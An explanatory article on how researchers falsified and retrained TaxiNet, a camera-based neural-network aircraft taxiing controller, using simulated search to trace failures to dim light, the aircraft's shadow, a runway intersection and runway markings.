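# TaxiNet: falsifying and retraining a camera-based aircraft taxiing controller

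## The TaxiNet controller and its requirement

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway's centerline. A neural network trained on labelled pictures of runways estimates the aircraft's position relative to the centerline, and a conventional controller turns the estimate into a steering command. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Cruz and Boeing describe how they used a flight simulator to find conditions that made the system fail, traced the causes and retrained the network. They call TaxiNet "a simple prototype not intended for deployment", so its failure rates don't apply to aircraft in service.

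Boeing built the system for Assured Autonomy, a research program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. DARPA (2017) announced the program in August of that year, with driverless vehicles and unmanned aircraft in mind. The program targeted a gap in how engineers certify machines, since safety standards were developed for systems with a human in the loop. According to the program's page, *Assured Autonomy*, current practice also assumes that a system stops learning once it is in use. Neural networks are hard to certify this way even when they do stop learning, because the rule a network uses to find a centerline comes from training rather than from an engineer, and nobody can check it line by line. DARPA wanted "continual assurance", meaning evidence of safety and correct function both at design time and during operation.

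The program paired companies that had vehicles with research groups that had tools. Boeing led the evaluation in the air, Northrop Grumman under water and a US Army center on land. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists tracking the centerline while taxiing and detecting and avoiding obstacles on the runway as two of the problems Boeing worked on. Berkeley contributed VerifAI, a toolkit that samples test conditions, runs a simulator and scores each run. The first phase, which had ended by January 2020, lasted 18 months and included trials in simulation and on a small test aircraft. TaxiNet was one of several networks that Boeing produced for the program. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, analyzes two others, one that recognizes obstacles and one that predicts collisions during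 landing.

Centerline tracking is a good test case because the task is easy to state but the line can be hard to detect. Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues point out in *Case Study* that airports paint centerlines in standard shapes and colors, but skid marks, poor light and bad weather can hide them.

### One control cycle

A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes a picture. The network receives only that picture, not earlier ones, and outputs two numbers. The first is the cross-track error (CTE), the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline in metres, which Kadron and colleagues measure from the nose wheel. The second is the heading error (HE), the angle in degrees between the aircraft's heading and the centerline. Because the camera is on the wing, the painted line does not run up the middle of the picture when the aircraft is perfectly placed, so the network has to learn that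 offset from its training images.

The two numbers go to a controller, a steering rule that engineers wrote by hand, which outputs a steering angle or the equivalent. As the aircraft rolls forward, its position and heading change, and the camera takes the next picture from the new place. Each estimate therefore affects the next picture, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop.

In the Berkeley experiments, a commercial flight simulator called X-Plane simulated everything outside the network and the controller. It rendered the camera images and calculated how the aircraft moved. It also provided the true CTE and HE at every moment, so the researchers could check the network's estimates against them, which is much harder to do on a real runway.

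A published steering rule makes the loop easier to follow. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this one at Stanford with a much smaller network trained for the same task:

steering angle = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the sideways position in metres and θ the heading error in degrees. This steering rule is an illustration, not Boeing's own controller. It is proportional, so the aircraft steers back harder the farther it is from the line and the more it points away from it. Katz and colleagues pair the rule with two simple equations of motion. In a time step of Δt seconds, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where φ is the steering angle, v the taxi speed (5 m/s) and L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m).

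*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule in a test that starts with the aircraft 5 m to one side of the line and pointing 10° further outward. If the network's estimates are exact and the rule's output is also in degrees, the first steering angle is −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1°. One second later, the heading error has dropped from 10° to a little under 2°. Even with exact estimates, however, the aircraft is now further from the line, at almost 5.9 m, because it was still rolling outward while it turned. The next steering angle, about −5.2°, turns the nose past parallel to the line, and the aircraft begins to move back toward it.

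### Why accuracy on single images is not enough

Averaging the network's errors over a few thousand labelled pictures does not establish whether the aircraft stays on the line.

Suppose the network's position estimate is always 2 m too high, while its heading estimate is exact. The aircraft settles only when nothing changes any more. For p to stay constant, the true heading error must be zero. For the heading to stay constant, the steering angle must be zero, and so the two *estimated* terms in the rule must cancel:

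0.74 × (p + 2) + 0.44 × 0 = 0

The solution is p = −2. The aircraft settles 2 m to the other side of the line and keeps rolling there, parallel to the runway, even though the controller is working as designed. The loop can't correct this because the error comes from its only source of information about the line.

A heading bias does the same kind of damage less obviously. Let the position estimate be exact and the heading estimate always 3° too high. The true heading error at rest is still zero, so the controller receives 3°, and

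0.74 × p + 0.44 × 3 = 0

gives p = −1.78. An error purely in *angle* leaves the aircraft about 1.8 m off in *distance*. Each degree of constant heading bias costs roughly 0.6 m. The figure depends on the ratio of the two coefficients and so on the choice of rule, but not very delicately. An earlier Stanford rule for the same small network, from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, weights position by 0.015 and heading by 0.008, and there a 3° bias leaves the aircraft 1.6 m off.

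If the position error stays at 2 m but alternates every second between too high and too low, the average absolute error over the pictures is the same as before. But in the same equations, with one-second steps, the aircraft ends up weaving only about 4 cm to either side of the line, because each wrong command undoes the one before it and the aircraft is too slow to follow them. So two networks with identical scores on single images can leave the aircraft 2 m off or practically centered, depending on whether the errors persist from one picture to the next. In a real scene they often would, because whatever misleads the network, such as the light, a marking or a shadow, is usually still there a second later.

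In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested a version of Boeing's network on 11,108 images from the company and found mean absolute errors of 1.185 m for CTE and 7.86° for HE. They do not say whether this is the version that went to Berkeley. Under the illustrative rule, a 7.86° error in the HE estimate would hold the aircraft about 4.7 m from the line if its sign never changed, but would hardly matter if its sign alternated. The reported averages are compatible with either pattern because they leave out the sign of the errors.

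Feedback creates a second difficulty. An aircraft that drifts produces pictures from unusual positions, where the network may be less accurate. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the images into five bands across the taxiway and counted how often the network's estimate fell in the right band. It did so for 84% of images from the central band, but only 25% from the outermost left band and 36% from the outermost right. In 38% of the pictures from the far left, the estimate put the aircraft in the central band, and a controller given that estimate would not steer to correct the aircraft's position. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute the pattern to training mainly on runs in which the aircraft followed the centerline. A test set made up largely of centered pictures would not reveal it.

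Formal guarantees about single images have the same limitation. By 2020 several tools could prove that no small change to a given image's pixels would shift a network's output by more than a stated amount. Julian and colleagues argue that such a property relates one input to one output, while safety in a closed loop depends on many steps in succession. To learn whether the aircraft stays on the line, one has to let the network steer and watch where the aircraft goes.

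### The requirement and the robustness value

Watching is of use only with a precise idea of what counts as failure. Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet should always keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline. The Berkeley team wrote it as a specification in Metric Temporal Logic, a notation for statements about what must hold at which times. In words:

- *always:* at every moment of the run, |CTE| ≤ 1.5 m.

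Every run lasted 30 seconds. In many of them the researchers wanted the aircraft to start up to 8 m from the line, so as to cover more situations, and an aircraft that starts 8 m out has broken the strict version before it moves. For those runs they used a weaker one:

- *eventually:* at some moment within the first 10 seconds the aircraft is within 1.5 m of the centerline, and it stays there for the rest of the run.

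Either specification gives a yes or a no, but VerifAI uses a finer measure called the robustness value, usually written ρ. It is positive when the run met the specification, negative when the run broke it, and zero on the boundary. Its size is the margin, here in metres. For the strict version, Fremont and colleagues explain that ρ is the negative of the greatest deviation beyond the permitted 1.5 m, which equals the smallest value of 1.5 − |CTE| during the run. An aircraft that strayed at most 1.2 m from the line scores +0.3, and one that strayed to 4 m scores −2.5.

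The weaker version looks more complicated, because the moment at which the aircraft must have arrived is left open. The standard way of turning such a formula into a number, due to Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas, replaces "always" with a minimum over time and "at some moment" with a maximum. So for each candidate arrival time t between 0 and 10 seconds, take the smallest value of 1.5 − |CTE| from t to the end of the run, and then pick the t that gives the best result. But a later t leaves fewer moments over which to take the minimum, so waiting can only raise the result or leave it unchanged. The best choice is always t = 10, and the whole formula reduces to

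ρ = the smallest value of 1.5 − |CTE| from second 10 to second 30.

The table illustrates this with two invented runs, giving the aircraft's distance from the centerline in metres. Between consecutive listed moments, that distance never exceeds the larger of the two listed values.

| Second | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | ρ (weaker version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 − 1.1 = +0.4 |
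| Run B | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.5 − 2.3 = −0.8 |

Run A starts farther out and passes. Run B reaches the line sooner but fails because it wanders off at second 20, although it finishes well inside the limit. Both runs fail the strict version, with values of −4.5 and −2.5 that depend only on where the aircraft started, which is why the researchers needed the weaker version. An aircraft with the constant 2 m bias from the earlier example would score about −0.5 on the weaker version if it started on the line, since it would drift out to 2 m and stay there. A constant heading bias of a little over 2.5° is enough for a negative score under the illustrative rule.

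A numerical score can guide a search for failures. A run that scores +0.1 only just passed, so conditions near it are a sensible place to look. A plot of ρ against the time of day also shows where the margin shrinks, in more detail than a list of passes and fails would.

The number reflects only the worst moment of a run, so an aircraft that reaches 1.6 m for an instant scores −0.1, the same as one that stays there for twenty seconds. Heading doesn't affect it. A negative value can mean anything from a slight excursion to leaving the runway, so the Berkeley team also reported the share of runs in which the aircraft left the runway entirely.

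Other papers on Boeing's system use different limits. Păsăreanu and colleagues use two that came from Boeing. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centerline, which they treat as the edge of the taxiway, and its heading must stay within 35° of the centerline's direction. An aircraft 3 m off the centerline breaks the 1.5 m requirement but meets the 8 m one, so failure rates from different papers can't be compared without checking which limits they use.

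### Several networks, one name

The name TaxiNet also has several meanings. Fremont and colleagues use it for Boeing's whole system, while Păsăreanu and colleagues use it for the network inside that system. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues use it for a benchmark based on the Stanford work, which includes the Stanford steering rule and a simulated Cessna 208B.

The networks differ greatly in size. The Boeing network that Kadron and colleagues describe has 24 layers and takes a color picture of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 input numbers. The Stanford network, which Kadron's team calls TinyNet, takes a gray picture of 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Julian and colleagues made it small partly so that verification tools could handle it quickly. Kadron's team found that the tools available to them could not handle Boeing's network. Proofs about "TaxiNet" therefore tend to concern the small network,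 and those proofs do not carry over to Boeing's.

Boeing gave the Berkeley team an initial version of the network to test without describing its training images, so the team did not know in advance where the gaps might be. Boeing told them the training parameters only after they had run all the experiments and drawn their conclusions. The team then trained their own copy and repeated everything to make sure that small differences between the two sites' computers had not affected the results. The findings were qualitatively the same.

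All of Fremont and colleagues' published numbers come from this second round, so the percentages describe Berkeley's copy, which is the "original network" in the comparisons with retrained ones. The blind handover supports the claim that the search can find weaknesses nobody had pointed out to the searchers.

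## How test conditions were generated and searched

The Berkeley team looked for TaxiNet's weaknesses by falsification, which means searching for counterexamples, or sets of conditions under which a system breaks its specification. The search does not require looking inside the network, and VerifAI also treats the simulator as a black box (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019).

### One test from start to finish

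Every run in the search went through the same five steps.

1. A short program draws the conditions: the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and where the aircraft starts and which way it points. The program is in Scenic, a programming language in which a program defines a probability distribution over scenes.
2. VerifAI sends the drawn values to a client program inside X-Plane. The client sets up the scene through X-Plane Connect, an open-source plugin. According to NASA's *ARC Code TI*, a software catalog entry, researchers use this toolbox to control simulated aircraft and read back their state over a network.
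3. TaxiNet steers the aircraft for 30 seconds.
4. The client reports what happened, and VerifAI computes the robustness value ρ.
5. VerifAI adds a row to a table, with the drawn conditions and the score.

Suppose the program draws 9 am, cloud type 4, 60% rain and an aircraft starting 700 m down the runway, 5 m left of the centerline, with its nose pointed 12° to the right. X-Plane keeps time in GMT, eight hours ahead of the airport, so the program converts 9 am to 5 pm GMT and then to 61,200 seconds after midnight. The X-Plane interface, which Fremont and colleagues wrote for this study, translates positions measured along the runway into the simulator's coordinates. If the aircraft reaches the centerline in time but later strays 2.3 m from it, the new row contains the six drawn values and ρ = −0.8.

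The table kept successful runs as well as failures, whereas the sample settings in VerifAI's *Basic Usage* save only the runs that broke the specification. Keeping both makes it possible to compute a failure rate for each condition. If the table listed only failures and half of them happened in rain, rain might be dangerous, or the program might have drawn it half the time.

### What the Scenic program draws

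*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) includes a slightly updated version of the whole program, which is only 16 lines long and draws six values. In the table, "uniform" means every value in the range is equally likely, and the last column is calculated from the distributions.

| Feature | How the program draws it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | uniform, 6 am to 6 pm | 1 run in 12 starts in any given hour |
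| Rain | none in 2/3 of runs; otherwise uniform, 25–100% | rainy runs average 62.5% |
| Cloud type | any of types 0–5 without rain; only types 3–5 with rain | types 0–2: 1/9 of runs each; types 3–5: 2/9 each |
| Sideways start | uniform, up to 8 m left or right | 81% of runs start more than 1.5 m off |
| Distance along the runway | uniform, 0 to 2,000 m | 5% of runs start in any given 100 m |
| Heading | uniform, up to 30° left or right | 1/3 of runs start within 10° of straight |

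The cloud figures depend on whether it rains, because rain limits the available cloud types. Type 0, the clear end of the scale, can occur only in a dry run, where it has a 1/6 chance, so its overall probability is 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9. Type 3, a heavy cloud type, has the same 1/9 probability from dry runs plus 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 from rainy ones, for a total of 2/9. It is therefore twice as common as clear sky, even though the program picks evenly among the available types.

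Time of day and weather are independent in the program, so a cloudless start between 2 and 3 pm has a probability of 1/12 × 1/9, or 1 in 108. A batch of 4,000 runs would contain about 37 such starts. That is enough to notice a large effect, but not many if the runs are also divided by starting position.

Some of the limits come from how the simulator behaves. Rain starts at 25% because X-Plane seemed to render none below roughly that value. If the program had sampled 10%, the table would have listed rain for a run whose camera images showed none, and readers would have concluded that light rain was harmless.

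Fremont and colleagues also chose the starting ranges so that the aircraft always started on the runway and, if it tracked properly, stayed on it for the full 30 seconds. They made sure that the aircraft could always reach the centerline within 10 seconds, because otherwise some runs would have failed however well the network performed, and the failure rate would have included impossible tasks as well as TaxiNet's mistakes.

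The search could find only failures in conditions that the six features can describe. The program does not vary the runway or the season, and it never tests at night. The team originally varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the runway too, but dropped this feature after finding in experiments that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet.

### Conditions instead of pixels

Time of day and cloud type are semantic features, meaningful properties of a scene. A search could instead change the pixels directly. In a pixel-level attack, an algorithm makes many tiny changes to an image, often too small for a person to notice, until the network's output is badly wrong. For the Boeing network that Kadron and colleagues describe, that would mean searching over 216,000 input numbers, compared with six for the Scenic program.

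A semantic search is smaller than a pixel-level one, but its more important advantage is that it finds situations an aircraft could meet on an ordinary day, such as being 3 m left of the line at 8 am under heavy cloud. Engineers can then add pictures of those conditions to the training set or avoid using the system in them. A pixel-level counterexample is typically a precise pattern that no ordinary scene would produce, so it matters most if somebody can tamper with the camera's output.

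Dreossi and colleagues used this kind of search to test a simulated self-driving car that had to steer past a broken-down car and some traffic cones. As they varied the scene, the falsifier found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and crashed. The researchers had to include the car's color among the features to vary, though they didn't need to suspect that orange would cause a problem.

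Each TaxiNet counterexample is also a failure of the whole closed loop, not just a wrong estimate from one image. Fremont and colleagues stress both points when they argue that the failures they found could easily arise in the real world. Their argument depends on X-Plane, since a semantic counterexample is only as realistic as the simulator's image of it. A network might fail on X-Plane's version of an overcast morning but handle a real one, or the reverse. Searching over pixels is also useful, and other researchers later tried it on TaxiNet networks.

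### Random, Halton and cross-entropy sampling

VerifAI chooses which points in the space of conditions to test using either passive samplers, which ignore the scores of earlier runs, or active samplers, which use them. The TaxiNet study used two passive methods and one active method. VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists two other active methods, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimization.

**Random sampling** draws the conditions for each run independently from the program's distributions. Some draws land close together by chance while other regions stay empty, which wastes some runs. But the share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate under those distributions, and its error is easy to calculate.

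**Halton sampling** replaces chance with a fixed sequence that fills the range evenly. To get the first number in the sequence, write the run's number in binary and mirror its digits behind the point. Run 1 gives 0.1 in binary, which is 0.5. Run 2 is 10 in binary, which becomes 0.01, or 0.25. Run 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, or 0.75. Dakota's *halton*, a manual page for an engineering software package, gives the same opening values, followed by 0.125 and 0.625. Stretched over the program's daylight hours, the first seven are:

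noon, 9 am, 3 pm, 7:30 am, 1:30 pm, 10:30 am, 4:30 pm

Each new time falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. After seven runs the times are 90 minutes apart, whereas seven random times would leave a largest gap of about four hours on average. A second feature uses base 3 instead of base 2, a third uses base 5, and so on through the primes, which keeps the features from rising and falling together. In base 3 the sequence starts 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, so the first four starting distances along the runway would be about 667, 1,333, 222 and 889 m.

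Halton sampling suits questions such as how performance changes over the day, where only a few simulations can be run and gaps between samples matter. Fremont and colleagues used it for follow-up tests that varied only the time of day and to generate one of the retraining sets.

**Cross-entropy sampling** uses the scores from each batch of tests to choose the next batch. In its standard form, it draws a batch, keeps the worst few percent, fits a new distribution to those, draws the next batch from it, and repeats. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn explain in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that the method began as a way to estimate very small probabilities, below about 1 in 10,000.

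In this invented example, the only feature is the time of day, divided into four blocks. Each batch has 100 runs, and the sampler keeps the 10 with the lowest ρ.

| Time of day | Runs in batch 1 | Among the 10 worst | Runs in batch 2 | Among the 10 worst | Share of batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 am | 25 | 6 | 60 | 8 | 80% |
| 9 am–noon | 25 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| noon–3 pm | 25 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 20% |
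| 3–6 pm | 25 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The search fits the distribution by counting how many of the worst runs fall in each time block. Six of the ten worst runs in the first batch fell between 6 and 9 am, so 60% of the second batch comes from that block. After two rounds, four fifths of the runs are in the early morning.

In the example, two blocks now have a share of zero, so the sampler will never test them again, even if one contains a short but severe failure that ten runs missed. A common remedy is to average the new shares with the old ones. Equal weighting after the second batch would leave each of the two blocks with 5%.

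Good evidence from outside aviation supports the cross-entropy method. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, guided it with robustness values, as VerifAI does. On a set of benchmark systems, it found violations faster and more consistently than the other search methods they tested.

If 70 of the 100 runs in the second batch fail, that is because the sampler has moved toward failures, so the raw failure share is no longer a good estimate of the failure rate under the original distribution. Kroese and colleagues describe the standard correction, which weights each run by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the new one. A 7 am run from batch 2 would get a weight of 25/60, or about 0.42, and a 10 am run would get 25/10, or 2.5. The correction fails for batch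 3 because that batch has no late-morning runs to weight.

### Letting an outside sampler set parameters

Cross-entropy sampling did not originally work with Scenic, because a Scenic program defined one fixed distribution, while an active sampler such as cross-entropy changes the distribution as it runs. To combine the two, Fremont and colleagues added external parameters, which are values that a Scenic program leaves for other software to choose.

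When Scenic generates a scene, it first gets all the external values from the outside sampler. It then treats them as constants and samples everything else as usual. If the sampler is active, Scenic also passes it the previous scene's score.

The change to the program text is small. Scenic's documentation gives the example of replacing `Range(5, 15)`, an ordinary uniform draw, with `VerifaiRange(5, 15)`. The default is Halton sampling, and one more line switches to cross-entropy. With the same replacement for TaxiNet's starting distance, the sampler would concentrate on the troublesome stretches of runway while the weather stayed random.

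Users can give the cross-entropy sampler a non-uniform starting distribution. For example, a user who suspects that the controller fails in the first 400 m of the runway could put half the probability there. Depending on the scores, the sampler would then focus more on that stretch or move away from it. VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler handles only piecewise-constant distributions, so Scenic approximates a smooth starting distribution with a piecewise-constant one.

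### The baseline failure rates

The first experiment used plain random sampling. The team ran more than 4,000 simulations, totaling over 33 hours of simulated taxiing, and scored them against the weaker specification. TaxiNet met it in 55.2% of the runs, and the aircraft left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

So 44.8% of runs failed, and roughly one failure in five ended off the runway. Most failures were therefore less drastic.

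Chance in the draws adds some uncertainty. For a share p measured on N independent runs, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

With N = 4,000, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points for the 55.2% figure and 0.9 for the 9.1% figure. A fresh batch from the same program, with the same network, would probably give similar results. The margins cover only this sampling variation, not differences between X-Plane and a real runway or variation from training the network again.

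The test results don't measure how often TaxiNet would fail in service. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for failures, from estimating the probability of failure, which requires a model of how likely each condition is in the real environment. The Scenic program isn't such a model. Fremont and colleagues made its distributions mostly uniform to cover the space of conditions, without measuring how often, for example, aircraft start 7 m from the centerline with the nose turned 25° away from it.

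The overall failure rate depends on the mix of test conditions. A hypothetical network might fail in 90% of early-morning runs and 30% of all others. If a quarter of the test runs are in the early morning, its overall failure rate is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%. If only one run in twenty is in the early morning, the same network fails 33% of the time.

The baseline failure rate could be too high or too low for real operations. Many runs start far from the line, which could raise the rate, but the program leaves out night, snow and every other runway, any of which could be harder for the network. With better data on real operations, one could reweight the existing runs using the correction that Kroese and colleagues describe, but only for conditions that the program had drawn. The rate is also per 30-second run, not per flight, and an aircraft may taxi for much longer than 30 seconds.

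The baseline shows that failures were common across the range of conditions the team meant TaxiNet to handle, and that finding one didn't require a sophisticated search. At a 44.8% failure rate, random sampling needs 2.2 runs on average to find the first counterexample, and the chance of ten passes in a row is under 0.3%. About one run in 11 leaves the runway.

Corso and colleagues note that random search becomes inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, and that a score such as ρ can then be used to guide the search toward less safe runs. If TaxiNet had failed only once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 4,000 random runs would have contained no failures about two times in three. With TaxiNet, however, a guided search would have concentrated runs in a few bad regions and left the others nearly empty. Random sampling put about 170 runs in every half-hour of the day, which gave the team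 enough data to compare good conditions with bad ones. They used cross-entropy sampling only later, to learn where a retrained network still failed.

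## Which conditions caused failures

Fremont and colleagues found most of TaxiNet's failure patterns by plotting the table of runs, one feature at a time. VerifAI can also analyze the table automatically, for example by grouping similar failures, but they judged that six features were few enough to inspect by eye. Their time-of-day plot shows each run's robustness value as a dot, with a line through the median for each half-hour.

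A plot like this leaves out the other five features, which could be misleading if they changed along with the one on the axis. Here they mostly don't, because the Scenic program drew time, position and heading independently. The 8 am and 11 am runs therefore had the same mix of weather and starting points, apart from chance. If their medians differ by a lot, the cause is the hour or something that changes with it. The exception is clouds and rain, which the program drew together.

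Fremont and colleagues list time of day, cloud type and distance along the runway, but not rain, as features with a large effect.

### Early morning

Almost every TaxiNet run in the late morning met the weaker specification, but in the early morning the system consistently failed to track the centerline. The overall failure rate of 44.8% is therefore an average over times of day with very different failure rates.

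Fremont and colleagues attribute the early failures to dim light. That is plausible, but the plot can't establish it, because the sun's direction and the light's color also change with the hour. The cloud results below give some indirect support, since dark clouds at 8 am made tracking much worse, as one would expect if the network already had too little light. A direct test would keep the sun's position fixed and change only the brightness of the image.

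### Clouds

Fremont and colleagues plotted TaxiNet's performance by time of day for three of X-Plane's six cloud types: no clouds, moderate "overcast" clouds and dark "stratus" clouds. TaxiNet did much worse under stratus clouds than under a clear sky at 8 am, but much better at 2 pm. Whether clouds hurt the system thus depends on the hour, and a single average for each cloud type would have hidden part of both effects.

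Clear-sky runs never have rain, but half the runs with any of the three heavy cloud types do. If stratus is one of those types, as its darkness suggests, rain may have caused some of the worse tracking under stratus at 8 am. Rain probably doesn't explain the afternoon results, because it would have to make tracking easier.

The clear-sky curve was also irregular, with performance improving and worsening over the day. On its own, this is weak evidence that the time of day mattered. Each half-hour has only about 18 or 19 clear-sky runs, and their starting points varied so much that the median would change somewhat from one half-hour to the next even if the time of day had no effect.

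### The shadow experiment

TaxiNet did poorly under clear skies between 2 and 3 pm, which was surprising because the runway is bright then and its markings are easy to see. Too much brightness couldn't be the reason, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time.

The researchers compared pictures from different hours and saw that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. The researchers suspected that a strong shadow was causing errors in the network's estimates, which would explain why results were good at noon and bad at 2 pm, and why clouds improved the 2 pm results. Because they had formed this idea by looking at the failures, they needed to test it on new runs.

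A second Scenic program removed clouds and fixed the aircraft's starting position, so that only the time of day varied. Halton sampling spread the times evenly. The experiment had two versions, one with the usual settings and one with X-Plane's shadow rendering switched off.

With shadows on, performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon. With shadows off, the fluctuations disappeared.

Fixing the position removed the scatter that made the earlier curve hard to read. More importantly, the runs with and without shadows covered the same hours and sun positions. If the angle or color of the sunlight had caused the fluctuations, they should have remained without the shadows. Nobody could run this comparison on a real runway. The closest substitute would be waiting for a cloud, which would dim the whole scene as well as weaken the shadow.

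The switch removed every shadow in the scene, not just the aircraft's, although an open runway has little else to cast one. The result also doesn't explain why the aircraft's shadow caused the network's errors. The shadow's edge might look like a painted line, or the training data might have included too few shadows.

Torfah and colleagues found the same problem a year later, while building a program to warn of failures. On clear afternoons, their simulated aircraft left the runway in most runs. Under heavy afternoon clouds, the warnings were much rarer. They inferred that the network may not have been trained on pictures from those hours.

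### The same hours in NASA's tests

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested a centerline tracker they call ACT (Autonomous Center Line Tracking). *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2021) attributes ACT to an unnamed industrial partner. ACT is probably a version of TaxiNet, because it has the same design and Yu worked at Boeing and had co-written Kadron and colleagues' case study of Boeing's network. It may not use the network that went to Berkeley, however.

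The NASA team used its own tool, SYSAI, which builds a statistical model of the system's behavior from the runs so far. SYSAI uses that model to choose the next test, favoring conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior. The simulator was again X-Plane.

In clear weather, ACT's success rate was high from about 9 am to 1 pm. It was lower before 9 am, which He and colleagues attribute to darker pictures. The rate dropped sharply to very low values after 1 pm, when part of the wing begins to cast a shadow on the runway.

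They also report that the network's training pictures came from 9 am. This suggests that the morning and afternoon failures both happened because the network had not trained on dim pictures or pictures with the wing's shadow. If Boeing trained the Berkeley team's network on similar pictures, the same explanation would apply there. If this explanation is right, the failures reflect the choice of training data more than the difficulty of the task.

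The NASA result shows that the pattern doesn't depend on Berkeley's search method or its strict limit. NASA counted ACT as successful if it stayed within 40 feet (12.2 m) of the centerline, about eight times the 1.5 m that Boeing's requirement allows. The result isn't a fully independent confirmation, though, because the simulator was the same and the tracker probably came from the same company.

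Success rates for ACT depend heavily on the chosen limit. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) varied the starting position and heading and scored the runs against several limits. Almost no runs succeeded at 30 feet, around half did at 40 feet, and all of them did at 50 feet. The time-of-day percentages might therefore be quite different with a limit 10 feet tighter or looser, so the hours at which performance changes are more informative than the percentages.

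Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) found a different pattern in one network from the Stanford work. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, they calculated the starting positions from which the aircraft would leave the runway. These positions were about the same in the evening, when the aircraft's shadow was visible in the camera picture, as in the morning. Overcast skies also made little difference.

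| Tests | Network | Limit | Effect of a visible shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Berkeley's copy of Boeing's network | 1.5 m, after 10 s | strong fluctuations, which vanish with shadows off |
| Torfah and colleagues | a TaxiNet network trained on CTE labels | 2.5 m, after 10 s | most runs on clear afternoons leave the runway |
| He and colleagues | ACT | 12.2 m (40 ft) | success rate drops sharply after 1 pm |
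| Chakraborty and colleagues | Stanford network | 10 m | little change between morning and evening |

Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the cloud result to an averaging filter that shrinks each picture before the network receives it. The filter blurs differences in color but leaves the runway markings recognizable. It may also weaken shadows.

In the tests of the Stanford network, a run counted as a failure only if the aircraft reached the edge of the runway, 10 m from the centerline, within 10 seconds. So the network may be less sensitive to shadows, or its shadow errors may be too small to take the aircraft that far off the centerline.

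### Runway intersections and stray markings

TaxiNet behaved much the same wherever the aircraft started along the runway, except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where it steered the aircraft completely off the runway. The airport map shows that another runway crosses the test runway at about 1,450 m. In the simulated pictures from the crossing, the test runway's centerline and edge markings are not clearly visible.

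The lowest median robustness value here was −32, which means that in a typical run from that part of the runway the aircraft ended up more than 33 m from the centerline, far beyond the 1.5 m limit.

About 7.5% of all runs began in this 150 m window at the intersection, and 9.1% of all runs left the runway. If the median run left the runway throughout the window, at least half of the runs that began there did, or at least 3.75% of all runs. By this rough calculation, the intersection would account for at least 40% of all departures from the runway, and about 80% if every run in the window left it.

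At the crossing, the network fails because much of the information it needs is missing. A human pilot would remember where the line was a few seconds earlier and keep going straight, but TaxiNet has no such memory. The shadow failures are different because the centerline is still in the picture on a clear afternoon, and a better network could find it.

A marking at the side of the runway can also cause a failure. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) found that the Stanford network steered a simulated aircraft toward such a marking and off the edge of the runway at Grant County International Airport. The aircraft had started in the morning, 110 m down the runway and to the right of the centerline.

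To confirm the cause, they covered the marking with a patch in the color of the runway and repeated the run. The aircraft then completed its taxiing task. It also did so at 9 pm without the patch, because the marking was too dark to see.

They also pasted the bright morning version of the marking into the night picture at different strengths. The error in the network's position estimate shrank as the marking got fainter. As in the shadow experiment, they changed only one part of the scene, so the result showed that the marking was misleading the network.

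Darkness didn't help everywhere. When the aircraft started near the left edge at 190 m, the network lost the centerline at night and the aircraft left the runway, but in the morning it tracked the centerline successfully. The night results for this network may not apply to the Berkeley copy, which the 2020 search tested only between 6 am and 6 pm.

### Tire marks and skid marks

In 2021, Torfah and colleagues concluded that rubber on the runway could cause failures, though it had seemed harmless in 2020, when the Berkeley team dropped its superimposed tire mark from the search. In many of the 2021 simulations, the aircraft left the runway near the markers that indicate 1,000 feet (about 305 m). Close to those markers, a long region of black skid marks covered the white centerline, and the network's estimates there were wrong. Weather, time of day and starting position were not enough to predict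 these failures.

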